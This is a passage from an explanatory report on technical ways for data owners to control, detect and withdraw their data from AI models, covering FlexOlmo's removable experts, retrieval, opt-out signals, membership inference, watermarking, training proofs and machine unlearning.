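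Write *x* for the numbers that represent a token when it reaches the router, *Mᵢ* for expert *i* and *rᵢ* for its embedding. The expert's score is *rᵢ* · *x*, which is high when the token resembles the owner's data. The router keeps the *k* experts with the highest scores, and the block's output is

*y* = Σ *gᵢ* · *Mᵢ*(*x*), summed over those *k* experts

where the shares *gᵢ* come from the softmax function, which turns scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. A higher score gives a larger share.

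As an invented example, take three experts that are all in use, with scores of 2 for news, 1 for public text and 0 for code. The output is

*y* = 0.67 · *M*(news) + 0.24 · *M*(public) + 0.09 · *M*(code)

To switch off the news source, the operator deletes the news expert and its embedding. The same token then gives

*y* = 0.73 · *M*(public) + 0.27 · *M*(code)

The two remaining experts keep the same weights, and only their shares grow. In a larger model, the next-best expert would take the removed expert's place. Later blocks will receive different inputs, but none of them contains weights trained on the news data. Federated learning does not let data holders withdraw their data in this way.

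Shi and colleagues say that removing an expert guarantees complete removal of its data. This is true of the basic design if no other source contains the same material. They made sure their datasets didn't overlap, but a real news agency's stories also appear on other websites and could easily end up in the public model. The guarantee is also a little weaker with an optional last step, which tunes all the router embeddings together on public documents that resemble each owner's data. When an expert is later removed, the remaining embeddings have already adapted to it. Skipping this step lowers the average score in the full test from 52.4 to 51.3.

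### What the separation costs

That full test used a public set of general web text and seven sets that stood in for restricted data: news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit posts. Reddit, for example, limited outside access to its posts in 2023. The public model had 7 billion weights, and each owner's expert trained on 50 billion tokens. The combined model had 37 billion weights and used 20 billion of them for any one token.

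Shi and colleagues report an average relative gain of 41% over the public model across 31 tasks. The gain calculated from their average scores is smaller, at about 24% in the full test (from 42.4 to 52.4) and about 30% in the four-source test. Much of the gain came from subjects in which the public model was very weak, such as mathematics, where the score rose from 8.2 to 48.5, and coding, where it rose from 1.1 to 17.2.

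FlexOlmo also beat the best earlier method of combining separately trained models by 10.1%. That method, Branch-Train-Merge, runs several complete models and averages their next-token predictions. A mixture-of-experts model trained on all the data at once is a fairer comparison for measuring how much separation lowers quality. In the four-source test, such a model scored 46.3 with the same amount of compute as FlexOlmo, which scored 47.8. With twice the compute, enough to train on as much data as FlexOlmo had, it scored 51.5. Keeping the sources apart therefore lowers quality somewhat, but much less than leaving out the restricted data does.

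There is less evidence on opting out. Shi and colleagues removed only the news expert, and report that news writing got worse while unrelated tasks hardly changed. The possible loss was small, because the public model alone had scored 76.0 on news writing, compared with 80.7 for the full combination. Removing the mathematics expert would presumably reduce performance far more. An operator therefore has the most reason to resist a withdrawal when the data is most valuable.

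An owner who hands over an expert also has to consider whether someone could extract the training data from it. Shi and colleagues tested this with the mathematics data, which the expert had been trained on three times, making memorisation more likely. They gave the model the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 documents and had it generate ten continuations per document. They counted a document as extracted if any continuation was at least 90% similar to the original.

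| Model | Documents extracted |
|---|---|
| Public model, never trained on the mathematics data | 0.1% |
| Separate model trained on the mathematics data | 1.6% |
| FlexOlmo with the mathematics expert | 0.7% |

The same attack recovered 60% of documents from a model that Shi and colleagues had deliberately overtrained, so it can detect heavy memorisation. The 0.7% may still understate the risk, because someone with the weights can run the mathematics expert without most of the others. For sensitive data, Shi and colleagues recommend training the expert with differential privacy. A hospital would probably need to do this, since even 0.7% of 10,000 patient records is 70 patients.

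In follow-up work, Jiang, Chen and Pan (2026) argue in *MetaMoE* that FlexOlmo's experts are too isolated to work together well. Their method trains each expert partly on public stand-ins for the private data, then adjusts all the experts together. They test it on images as well as text and report better results than FlexOlmo's. After the joint adjustment, however, deleting one expert no longer leaves the others as they would have been without it.

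AI2 has run into a similar difficulty with post-training, the later stage in which a model learns to follow instructions and reason. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) finds that training only the experts, as FlexOlmo does, makes them significantly worse at this stage, probably because the attention layers also need to change. If an owner's data changes shared layers, deleting that owner's expert leaves some of the data's influence behind. In EMO, another AI2 project, experts develop their own specialisms during training. Each expert then corresponds to a topic and may draw on many owners' data, so no single owner could withdraw it.

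### Attribution-based control

FlexOlmo's removable experts serve part of a broader goal that OpenMined calls attribution-based control. Trask and Strahm, in *Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI*, define it by two criteria: data owners can control which of a model's predictions their data supports, and users can control which sources contribute to the predictions they receive. OpenMined's *Introduction to Attribution-Based Control (ABC)* adds that owners should decide how much to contribute to each prediction and be able to change their minds.

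Data owners could choose which questions their data helps answer, which would give them far more control than a right to withdraw. A hospital could let a model use its data to answer a doctor's question about depression, then refuse a recruiter's question a minute later. At present, it has to accept every future use of a model or none, and OpenMined thinks this is why most owners don't share their data.

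OpenMined blames two problems. The first is addition, which makes it impossible to tell whose data supports a prediction. The second is copying, because whoever gives away a copy of information loses control over what the recipient does with it. This applies to models as well as data, and the data owner has no say in how the model is used, whether the developer publishes the weights or keeps them private.

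To deal with addition, OpenMined proposes a model with two kinds of sections. A dense section, trained on all sources, would hold what most of them have in common, such as grammar and logic. Sparse sections would hold knowledge specific to one source, such as a company's manufacturing process. Differential privacy could separate the two kinds of knowledge, because it adds noise that suppresses whatever only a few sources contain. Whatever is still detectable despite the noise would go into the dense section, and the rest would stay with its source.

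To deal with copying, each source would keep its section on a server it controls, and the model would query those servers over a network. Enclaves and other encryption methods would protect the data and the queries in transit.

Most of this is a plan, and OpenMined lists three assumptions that researchers still need to test: that a network can separate common knowledge from specific knowledge, that the specific part can be divided by source, and that the parts can be combined efficiently. FlexOlmo is good evidence for the second and third at a moderate scale. It does not rely on the first because its shared part is trained only on public data. As a result, a hospital's recordings cannot improve the shared attention layers for anyone else.

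Another limit is that only whole modules can be switched off. A hospital's expert is trained on the recordings of all its patients, and the hospital decides whether to switch it off. If Niantic had trained a single module on the Pokémon Go scans, an individual player would have been as unable to withdraw from it as from an ordinary model. A player could hardly train her own module, because each expert in the FlexOlmo experiment needed billions of tokens.

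### Keeping the data in a separate store

Retrieval gives much finer control. The data stays in a store outside the model. For each question, the system searches the store for the closest items and passes them to the model with the question, and the model writes an answer from both. An owner can withdraw a single document by deleting it from the store, and no later answer can draw on it.

OpenMined's main example is RETRO, an early retrieval model. It matched GPT-3 with 7.5 billion weights instead of 175 billion, because it could look up facts that GPT-3 had to memorise. This shows that retrieval can replace a lot of memorised knowledge, but GPT-3 dates from 2020, so the comparison doesn't show whether the same is true for today's best models.

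A store can also give different users access to different items. *Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective* (2023) defines the source of an answer as any set of items that the system could have used to produce it for a particular group of users. If the store shows each group only the items that group is allowed to see, an answer cannot depend on anything else in the store. A photographer could therefore open her archive to newspapers and close it to defence contractors, provided the store can tell them apart.

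Deleting a document from the store has little effect if the developer also trained the model on it. The operator could also save whatever the store returns and, after enough queries, have its own copy of the useful part. OpenMined suggests using differential privacy for retrieval too, which limits what each answer reveals but doesn't stop an operator from keeping the answers.

Retrieval works well for facts in documents but less well for some other kinds of data. The depression detector needs a general ability to recognise signs of illness in a new voice, and training provides that better than looking up similar recordings does. OpenMined acknowledges that methods relying purely on stored examples attribute every prediction perfectly but generalise poorly.

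### Sources and purposes

A use ban restricts the purpose a model is used for, but an expert module or a document store divides a model by data source. FlexOlmo's router chooses experts using only *x*, which represents the input text. If a clinic and a recruitment company submitted the same transcript, the router would choose the same experts for both.

Somebody must therefore decide in advance which customers get which modules. Shi and colleagues mention two cases where this matters, data whose licence forbids commercial use and toxic text that should be active for researchers but not for the public. In the photographer's example, a developer could sell newspapers a model that includes the module trained on her images, and sell the defence contractor one without it. The developer would still have to find out what the contractor does, and a newspaper could still resell its copy.

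Judging each query by its content would be harder, because a traffic researcher and an army could send much the same request to find trucks in an aerial photograph. In the system that Trask and Strahm describe, the owner would not see the request. It reaches the owner's enclave encrypted, and the enclave runs its part of the computation without revealing the question. This protects a patient who asks about her illness, but it also hides a recruiter's purpose from the hospital. Even with proof that a clinic sent the question, the hospital would not know why the clinic asked it.

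Removable modules improve the remedy because a court or regulator could order a developer to supply the contractor with a model that lacks one named module. The developer could comply in minutes without retraining, and the model would perform only slightly worse on unrelated tasks. With an ordinary model, the developer has to retrain it or attempt to unlearn the data, which is much less certain.

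But if other modules recognise trucks nearly as well, the loss will hardly affect the contractor. Withdrawing her images may satisfy a photographer who mainly wants no part in a weapon, but one who wants to prevent the weapon has leverage only if her images are hard to replace.

### Who operates the switch

In practice, whoever runs a FlexOlmo module controls it, although AI2 (2025) wrote in its newsletter that FlexOlmo "keeps data owners in control even after the model has been deployed". A hospital that has handed over its module can ask the operator to delete it, but has no technical means of deleting it itself. OpenMined concedes that even a model divided by source is "unilaterally controlled by whoever possesses a copy".

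Outsiders need little from a data owner to modify FlexOlmo's published weights. In *FlexMoRE*, Pirchert, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) took the six experts that AI2 had released and subtracted the public model's weights from each, leaving only what the expert had learned from its own data. They then compressed those differences without further training or access to the data. The resulting model had 10.75 billion weights, compared with 33.27 billion for a version with full-size experts, and scored slightly higher on average (47.18 against 45.46). These experts were public and the work was legitimate. But anyone who had downloaded a hospital's expert could do the same after the hospital withdrew it, and the smaller version would be easier to fit in a drone.

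FlexMoRE was developed independently of AI2 by Danish Foundation Models, a project that builds open language models for Danish. According to AI2's *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026), the project hopes to draw on hospitals and public bodies that hold data they cannot share. It wants users to download just the experts they need and run them on their own hardware. This would be convenient and good for users' privacy, but a hospital could not recall an expert once people had downloaded it. In August 2025, AI2 invited organisations with sensitive data to become its first partners. Its July 2026 account of the Danish work mentions no owner that has switched off a module in a working service.

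An owner could keep the switch by running the module on its own server, as OpenMined proposes. Trask and Strahm compare the overall burden of their privacy technology to that of ordinary web encryption. That seems optimistic for a model built like FlexOlmo, where a token may need the same owner's expert in all 32 blocks, one after another. Suppose that a model writes an answer of 500 tokens and that each exchange with the owner's server takes 20 milliseconds. The waiting time alone, in the worst case, would be:

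| What the owner runs | Exchanges per answer | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| A FlexOlmo expert, used in every block | 16,000 | 5 minutes 20 seconds |
| A complete model, whose predictions the operator averages with others | 500 | 10 seconds |
| A document store, searched once | 1 | 0.02 seconds |

The middle row shows how Branch-Train-Merge would work over a network. FlexOlmo beat this method by 10.1%. The more closely the modules work together, the harder it is for their owners to keep them on their own machines. Retrieval is the practical choice where the data consists of facts to look up. For a skill such as recognising vehicles, an enclave on the operator's machine, with the owner holding the key, would avoid the network delay.

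## Showing what a model was trained on

The operator of a FlexOlmo model knows whose data trained each module. With an ordinary model, a photographer who suspects a breach of her licence first has to show that the developer trained on her pictures. She can look for written records, run statistical tests on the model, or ask the developer for proof.

### Records attached to data

A provenance record lists where data came from, on what terms and, ideally, which models were trained on it. Content Credentials, a standard that Adobe and Microsoft support, attaches a signed history to an image file. A companion specification lets the owner allow or refuse AI training, or mark it as "constrained" and explain the constraint in free text. A photographer could write "no military use", for example. But a program that collects millions of images probably would not be able to interpret the note, and anyone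 can remove the record by saving the image without it.

The record also covers only the file, so to find out which models were trained on the picture, she needs the developer's records, and the public ones give little detail. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. Under the European Commission's template, they list the web domains that supplied the most scraped content, so a summary might name a large picture agency but not an individual photographer. The requirement does not cover a specialised model that only recognises vehicles from the air.

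### Preference signals on websites

Websites can publish terms for crawlers, the programs that collect pages for search engines and AI developers. Many sites use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away from certain pages, but the file has no standard way to say what crawlers may do with the pages they fetch. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, set up a working group in January 2025 to develop one, according to *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025). The group's charter, in IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)*, covers preferences about AI "development, deployment, and use".

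The group's final review in September 2025 failed because members disagreed more strongly than the chairs had realised. According to IETF slides, the chairs asked to move the deadline from August 2025 to August 2026, but the group missed that date too. *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026) reports that the group's two main documents were still drafts in November.

One of them defines the preferences a site can express. The August 2026 version, by Keller and Thomson (2026), in *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, had two categories, AI training and search. A site that wanted to appear in search results but stay out of AI training would publish:

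`train-ai=n, search=y`

By late October the draft also distinguished a third use, feeding content to an AI system as it answers a question, according to AI観測ラボ's *robots.txtで「AI学習に使わないで」と伝えられる？* (2026). Cooper says the group was still arguing about this category.

The photographer cannot use any of these categories to ban military use. The third covers deployment, but only whether a running system may fetch her picture, not what someone does with a model that has already learned from it. She cannot add her own category either, because under Keller and Thomson's draft, software ignores any label it does not recognise, and a new label needs a further IETF standard. A compliant crawler would read `train-ai=y, military=n` as permission to train.

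A refusal of all training might not cover the drone's model either. The August draft defines AI training as modifying the learned parameters of a model "used to generate synthetic content". That definition probably excludes a program that labels trucks in a video feed. In April, most participants favoured a broader definition. Some of them worried about a "bait-and-switch" in which a developer trains a model for a non-generative purpose and later uses it generatively, according to IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026). The group has changed the wording again since August, so the gap may not last.

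The search category shows that a signal could in principle restrict a model's use. In Keller and Thomson's draft, a site that allows search also lets the search company train models on its pages, provided the company uses those models and their outputs only for search. A similar category could permit training only for civilian models, but the working group would have to agree on what counts as civilian.

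On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI backed a simpler signal. A site adds a few lines to robots.txt asking all crawlers not to use its pages for AI training, instead of listing each crawler by name. Kelley designed the signal, described in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, to work with the file's existing format. It has no formal standing at the IETF, but Cooper expects it could become the standard in practice, since all four companies have promised to support it by 2027.

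This signal is also a choice between all training and none. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* calls the company's support voluntary and says the signal covers "foundational generative AI training". *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google will also apply the signal to grounding, in which the Gemini chatbot bases an answer on web pages it has looked up.

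Creative Commons, the non-profit that publishes a widely used family of copyright licences, proposed its own signals in June 2025. They let a data holder accept AI use in return for credit, money or other support, or openness from the developer. Creative Commons designed them to work with the IETF's vocabulary, so they depend partly on the IETF's unfinished drafts. None of the signals restricts who deploys the model.

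All these signals are requests. Keller and Thomson write that preferences "are not a security mechanism" and that recipients can choose whether to follow them. The signals carry more weight in the EU, where copyright owners can opt out of the text and data mining exception in machine-readable form. Cooper notes that companies that have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI have also committed to respect machine-readable preferences.

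A dated copy of robots.txt can show what a site's owner asked crawlers not to fetch, and the server's logs can show which crawler fetched a page anyway, but neither shows that the developer trained on the page. A robots.txt file also applies only to the site that publishes it. If a photographer refuses training on her own site but a newspaper that bought her picture allows it, a crawler can copy the picture from the newspaper's site without encountering her refusal.

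### Testing a single item

If the records are missing, she can test the model itself. Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a given item was in a model's training data. It relies on the fact that models tend to make smaller errors on examples they trained on than on new ones. In its simplest form, the tester measures the model's error on the item, measures its average error on similar items that were certainly not in the training data, and takes the difference:

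*m* = (average error on unseen items) − (error on the suspect item)

A large positive *m* suggests that the model was trained on the item. But some pictures, such as a photograph of an empty runway, may give a low error in any model. Better tests therefore also run the item through reference models trained without it and check whether the suspect model has an unusually low error by comparison.

Tests of whether a model was trained on a single item work badly on today's large models. *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data* (Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues, 2026) reports that most existing tests do only slightly better than guessing on fair benchmarks. A fair benchmark draws the items the model was trained on and the items it wasn't from the same source. Otherwise, a test can seem accurate because it detects some other difference between the two groups, such as the age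 of the documents.

*Watermarking for Proprietary Dataset Protection* (Kirchenbauer, Bartoldson and colleagues, 2026) describes a further difficulty with text. Documents share many phrases, so a model can predict a news story well without having trained on it, because it trained on other stories about the same event. It can even produce a text that was never in its training data.

### Testing a whole collection

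Dataset inference tests whether a developer trained a model on a collection by pooling the weak evidence from all its items. The tester computes membership scores for the collection and for a similar set known not to be in the training data, then checks whether their scores differ by more than chance would explain.

Suppose that training on an item raises its score by only a twentieth of the normal variation between items. For one picture, that is invisible. The random variation in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so for *n* independent pictures the signal relative to the noise is

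0.05 × √*n*

which is 0.05 for one picture and 5 for 10,000. Chance alone would produce a value of 5 or more about once in 3.5 million tries. (This assumes that the tester knows precisely what unseen pictures would score.) An archive can therefore provide strong evidence even if none of its pictures does.

The second set is hard to find. The photographer could use unpublished frames from the same flights, but only if they are typical of the frames she released. If she published the sharpest ones, a model would respond differently to the two groups even if it had been trained on neither. Her best protection is to choose some pictures at random before publication and keep them private.

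Łapacz and colleagues offer a way round this for image generators, and they estimate what share of a collection the developer used rather than giving a yes or no. Their method has four steps:

1. A different kind of image generator makes a variation of each picture in the collection. The variations are new, so they stand in for unseen pictures.
2. The original pictures go through the same compression software that the generator uses. Both groups then have the same digital artefacts, and a difference in their scores is less likely to come from those.
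3. The tester runs both groups through the suspect model and computes several membership scores for each image.
4. A statistical procedure estimates what mixture of seen and unseen pictures would best explain the scores of the originals.

On a model with 1.5 billion weights, the estimated share was wrong by 5.8 percentage points on average. With a collection of 1,000 images, the procedure took about 42.5 minutes on one Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip. An earlier method has to train at least one imitation of the suspect model, which would have taken more than 1,500 hours on the same chip.

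The results come from five generators trained on ImageNet, a public collection of labelled photographs. Developers usually go through ImageNet many times in training, which makes traces easier to find than in a model trained on each picture once. Łapacz and colleagues tested only cases in which the developer had used at least part of the collection. With an average error of nearly 6 points, the method could easily give an estimate of 5% when the developer had used nothing, so the photographer would need an ordinary dataset inference test to show any use.

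### Marking data before release

A data holder can plant a watermark in her documents in advance, a hidden statistical pattern that a model learns in training. Text watermarks work because a sentence can usually be worded in several ways. The holder has a language model paraphrase her documents, using a secret key to bias its choices among equally suitable words. No single choice is suspicious, but a model that trains on enough of these documents acquires a slight preference for the same choices, which someone with the key can measure.

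Kirchenbauer and colleagues give the suspect model the start of a marked passage and check whether the word it considers most likely fits the key. They repeat this throughout the documents and obtain a score. To see how unusual the score is, they compute the same score with many random keys that nobody has planted anywhere. If the real key ranks *r*th among *M* keys, then

*p* = *r* / *M*

is the chance that a model that had never seen the marked text would give the real key such a high rank. A real key that comes first out of 1,000 has a *p*-value of 0.001. The random keys take the place of the held-out pictures in dataset inference, so the holder does not need a second set.

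They introduced this ranking because the usual formulas for *p*-values can fail. Certain combinations of model, document and key seem to produce high scores by themselves, and in one experiment a key kept producing suspicious results on models that had never trained on text marked with it. A data holder who relied on the standard formula could falsely accuse a developer of training on their data.

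They then compared watermarks with ordinary dataset inference on Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model from Alibaba, using 1,500 documents about invented events. They measured accuracy as the chance that a test scores a model trained on the data higher than one that wasn't, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The watermark test was close to guessing in the runs with the smallest amount of marked text, about 71,000 tokens or 0.05% of the training data, and perfect in the runs with the largest amount, 8.3 million tokens or 6.3%.

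Ordinary dataset inference did at least as well in most of these comparisons and was nearly perfect except when the model had seen very little of the data. But it had extra help from comparison documents or from other models trained with and without the data, which a real data holder rarely has. Some scores also come from very few trials. One watermark result of 0.75 is based on two positive and two negative cases.

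A modern training set might contain 10 trillion tokens, and 0.05% of that is 5 billion, far more than most data holders own. Watermarks are more promising for fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further on a small specialised dataset, because one hospital's records could make up most of that dataset.

In *Leave No Trace*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this case with a method called TRACE. It needs only the model's written answers, whereas Kirchenbauer and colleagues' test needs the model's next-word predictions at every position, which are costly to obtain through a commercial service. TRACE collects about 100,000 tokens of answers and scores the 40,000 positions where several words were plausible, because a watermark has the most influence there.

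Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three models with 3 to 7 billion weights on four marked question-and-answer datasets. The *p*-values ranged from 0.05, for a Microsoft model trained on medical questions, to about 10⁻¹⁷², for a Meta model trained on the same questions. A *p*-value of 0.05 is weak support for an accusation, because one in 20 models not trained on the marked data would score as high. The smallest values come from a standard formula, and it would be unwise to take them literally given Kirchenbauer and colleagues' warning. Still, most of the results are so far from chance that the conclusion probably holds.

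A watermark must be added before the data is released, so it cannot help someone whose data is already in circulation. Paraphrasing is also unsuitable for some material. A hospital would hesitate to let a language model reword clinical notes, since a small change could alter a dose or a diagnosis.

Pictures need a different technique. In 2020, Sablayrolles and colleagues at Facebook added faint patterns to images and could detect whether an image-recognition model had been trained on them, even when only 1% of its training images were marked. This is closer to the photographer's case than the text experiments are, but 1% of a collection of many millions is still a lot of photographs.

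### How much a positive result proves

The value of any of these tests depends on how common the breach is. Suppose the photographer tests 1,000 models, 10 of which were trained on her pictures. Her test catches 80% of those 10 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 990 (its false positive rate).

| | Models | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on her pictures | 10 | 8 |
| Did not train on them | 990 | about 50 |

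She now has about 58 flagged models, but only 8 of them, or 14%, were trained on her work, and the test missed two others that were. A lower false positive rate would help her far more than a higher detection rate. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the test would wrongly flag only about one model, and nearly nine in ten of the flagged models would be ones trained on her work.

Other evidence can also make a positive result more convincing. If the developer once downloaded her archive, and before testing she puts the chance that it trained on the pictures at 50%, a positive result from the original test raises that chance to 94%. Statistical tests are therefore much better for checking a particular suspicion than for searching through every model on Hugging Face.

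People can also interfere with the tests. In *What Really is a Member?*, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) added specially written text to training data and made existing membership tests perform well below random guessing. A developer could use this technique to hide that it trained on a document. A dishonest data holder might be able to do the reverse by posting passages that resemble her document across the public web, so that models seem to have trained on a document their developers never had.

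A correct result shows that the model was trained on the pictures, but it doesn't prove a breach. The developer might have obtained them through a newspaper whose licence allowed training, or from a public dataset with the wrong licence label. A watermark can help narrow down the source if the holder marks each customer's copy with a different key. Zhang and colleagues found that TRACE could tell which of several marked datasets a model had trained on, and the same approach could identify the copy that leaked.

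The tests also require access to the model. Anyone can measure errors on an open-weight model, but a customer of a hosted model often sees only its answers, and a photographer has no access to a model inside a contractor's drone. In practice, a test on a related public model may be most useful as grounds for asking a court to order the developer to disclose its records.

### Checking the developer's training records

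Developers know what they trained on, so the best evidence would come from them in a form that they could not easily fake. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, call this a proof of training data. The person who checks it, the verifier, could be a regulator or an auditor whom both sides trust. Their procedure works roughly as follows:

1. Before training, the developer computes a short code from all the items in the dataset. This code determines the model's random starting weights and the order in which it will see the items. If anyone changes one item, the whole order changes.
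2. During training, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at regular intervals.
3. Afterwards, the verifier receives the data, the training program and the checkpoints, and confirms that the starting weights and the order match the data.
4. The verifier measures *m*, the same quantity as in membership inference, at each checkpoint. A model does best on items it has just seen, so *m* should peak immediately after the segment of training that contained them.
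5. If a segment looks suspicious, the verifier repeats that part of the training and compares the resulting weights with the next checkpoint.

The fourth step works better than ordinary membership inference because the verifier can examine the model right after it was trained on an item, before later training weakens the effect. Choi and colleagues found this peak in the 124-million-weight version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and in the open Pythia models with up to 1 billion weights. The peak was clearer in the larger models.

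The new checks add about 1.3% to the computation used for the original training if the verifier examines 1% of the data. Repeating parts of the training takes further computation and requires suitable hardware. The checks caught a developer that spliced two training runs together to hide the first part of the second one, and another that invented the intermediate checkpoints.

They are much less effective against a developer that leaves out the photographer's pictures but otherwise reports its dataset honestly, because the verifier cannot measure *m* for pictures it does not know about. In the experiments, repeating a segment exposed some hidden additions, including undisclosed computer code that added 5% to one of 18 segments. But Choi and colleagues say that their method misses small additions and therefore "cannot yet detect copyright violations".

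Repeating a random sample of training segments is unlikely to show whether the photographer's pictures were used. If a large training run has 1,000 segments, the pictures appear in one of them, and the verifier repeats 10 at random, it has a 1% chance of picking the right one. Even if it picks that segment, a few hundred extra pictures may change the weights by less than ordinary hardware noise does. If the photographer supplies her pictures, the verifier could measure *m* for them at every checkpoint and look for an unexplained peak. This is a better test than any she could run on the finished model.

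The procedure also assumes that the dataset is complete before training starts, so it cannot cover reinforcement learning, in which a model produces training data as it goes by attempting tasks. Developers of leading models now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, so the procedure could cover only the earlier part of their training. The procedure also requires developers to show the verifier their data, code and weights, which few would do willingly.

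### Cryptographic proofs and attested hardware

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs, so the developer would not have to show anyone the data. The developer publishes a commitment, a code that ties the developer to one dataset without disclosing it, and then proves that its training program produced the model's weights from exactly that dataset. The proof covers every step of training, so the developer cannot secretly add other pictures.

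Proving how a model was trained is very slow. Kaizen, a system that Abbaszadeh and colleagues published in 2024, proved the training of an image-recognition network with 10 million weights. Checking the proof took a fraction of a second, but producing it took about 15 minutes for each training step of 16 images. Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run had 18,000 steps. At 15 minutes per step, the proof would take about 188 days, but the true figure would be far higher because GPT-2 has 12 times as many weights and its training steps are much larger.

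Proofs of fine-tuning have been extended to larger models. With a technique called LoRA, a developer leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, so there is much less to prove. A 2025 system called zkLoRA produced these proofs for Llama models with up to 13 billion weights. Such a proof could show which hospital's recordings a company used for fine-tuning, but not what data the original model was trained on.

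Hardware attestation takes far less computation. The enclaves described earlier, which can keep a model's weights locked on a customer's machine, can also be used to show how those weights were produced. The training program runs inside the enclave and computes checksums of itself, the dataset and the finished weights. The chip then signs a statement linking the three. Because the method uses ordinary arithmetic at close to normal speed, it has no built-in limit on model size. Nvidia's data-centre chips have supported enclaves since the H100 generation, but a large training run needs every chip, and the connections between them, to operate in protected mode.

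This method requires trusting the chip instead of the developer, but the developer usually has the chip in its own building. The TEE.fail attack is therefore more worrying here than in the clinic example. It extracted the keys that some enclaves use to sign their statements, so a developer that could carry it out could forge evidence about its own training. A regulator could reduce the risk by requiring training to take place in a data centre run by someone else.

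Cryptographic proofs and attestation share a weakness because both identify files by their codes. If a developer resizes a picture before adding it to its dataset, the copy has a different code, so the developer can correctly but misleadingly prove that the original file is absent. A verifier allowed to run a program over the dataset could search for near-copies as well. The photographer would also need to know that the weights in the proof are the ones the developer sold.

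A developer that broke a data holder's ban has no reason to volunteer its training checkpoints or codes for the data, so she would have to make providing them a term of the licence. Saving the checkpoints and computing the codes takes little effort during training, but nobody can reconstruct them afterwards if the developer did not keep them. The same records would later help to check whether the developer has removed her pictures.

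### From the model to its use

A fine-tuned model is a new set of weights with a new checksum, so a proof about the original no longer matches it. The contractor would need a second proof connecting the new model to the original. Statistical traces are more durable. Zhang and colleagues report that their watermark remained detectable after further training on large amounts of unmarked text, but the holder still needs access to the new version.

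Developers sometimes merge models by averaging their weights, which dilutes what each model learned from a particular source and further weakens the traces of that source. The merged model's training record is also incomplete if any of the original models is undocumented.

If a company trains a new model on an old model's answers, the new model's training records will truthfully list those answers and none of the photographs used to train the old model. A watermark in the old model's training text may survive in a weaker form, because the old model's writing carries some of the pattern. If the old model only labels vehicles, its labels may contain too little information for any pattern to survive.

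The photographer then has to show that the drone uses the model. None of this evidence shows who runs a model or why, and a traffic department and an air force could run identical copies. She would need a sales contract, a leaked document, a press release or the equipment itself. Even the Pokémon Go players could not find out whether their scans had shaped the version meant for Vantor, although the companies had confirmed the training.

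## Removing data from a trained model

Suppose the photographer has proved that the developer trained on her pictures and sold the model to a defence contractor. The developer agrees to take the pictures out, or a court orders it to. Deleting the image files is easy, but it doesn't change the model's weights. Machine unlearning is the attempt to change the weights so that the model behaves as if the developer had never used the pictures.

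### Exact and approximate unlearning

Training involves chance, because the starting weights and the order of the examples are usually random. The same dataset can therefore produce many different models. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, allow for this by defining unlearning in terms of probabilities. Write *A* for the training procedure, *D* for the full dataset, *F* for the items to remove and *U* for the unlearning procedure. Unlearning is exact if

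*U*(*A*(*D*), *F*) has the same distribution as *A*(*D* without *F*)

This means that every possible model is as likely to result from unlearning as from training without the photographer's pictures. Nobody can confirm this by looking at one set of weights, because different datasets can produce the same weights, and repeated runs on one dataset can produce different weights. The evidence has to come from the procedure the developer followed.

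The simplest exact method is to retrain from scratch without the pictures. The developer can't subtract their effect from the trained model, because each training step starts from the weights that earlier steps produced. A picture used early therefore slightly alters every later step.

Approximate unlearning aims for a model close to one retrained without the removed data, usually using a small fraction of the computation. Some methods continue training on the remaining data so that the influence of the removed data fades. Others adjust the weights so that the model performs worse on the unwanted items. Many of these methods have no proof of how close the result is to a retrained model.

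### Training in shards

Bourtoule and colleagues made exact unlearning cheaper by changing how the developer trains in the first place. Their method is called SISA, for "sharded, isolated, sliced, and aggregated". With a million pictures and 20 shards, it works like this:

1. The developer divides the pictures at random into 20 shards of 50,000. Each picture goes into only one shard.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard and passes no information between them.
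3. Within a shard, it adds the pictures in smaller groups, called slices, and saves a copy of the weights before each new slice.
4. To label a new image, all 20 models vote.
5. When someone withdraws a picture, the developer finds its shard, goes back to the copy saved before that picture's slice, and trains again from there without it.

Fulfilling one deletion request requires retraining a single model on at most 49,999 pictures, instead of one large model on 999,999. *Teaching Machines to Unlearn* (cleverhans, 2020) gives the general rule that splitting the data into *N* shards makes fulfilling a single request *N* times faster. Slicing speeds up retraining by at most another factor of 1.5 on average.

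The saving shrinks quickly as requests accumulate. With 20 shards, one random request has a 19/20 probability of not affecting a given shard, so the expected number of untouched shards after *K* requests is 20 × 0.95ᴷ.

| Requests | Shards expected to be untouched | Share of the training to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 5% |
| 10 | 12 | 40% |
| 20 | 7.2 | 64% |
| 60 | 0.9 | 95% |

A developer that collects 60 deletion requests and handles them together would save little computation compared with retraining the whole model. Handling them one at a time would take about as much computation as three full trainings. Bourtoule and colleagues conclude that sharding stops helping at about three requests per shard. They considered this limit acceptable because deletion requests in practice seemed to concern only about one item in a million. Objections to military use could arrive in much larger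 groups, since news like the Pokémon Go partnership might prompt thousands of people to withdraw in the same week.

Random sharding also works better for a person with one picture than for a photographer with 10,000, whose work would be spread across all 20 shards. A developer that expects whole collections to be withdrawn should keep each collection in its own shard. FlexOlmo takes a similar approach, using a separate expert for each data source.

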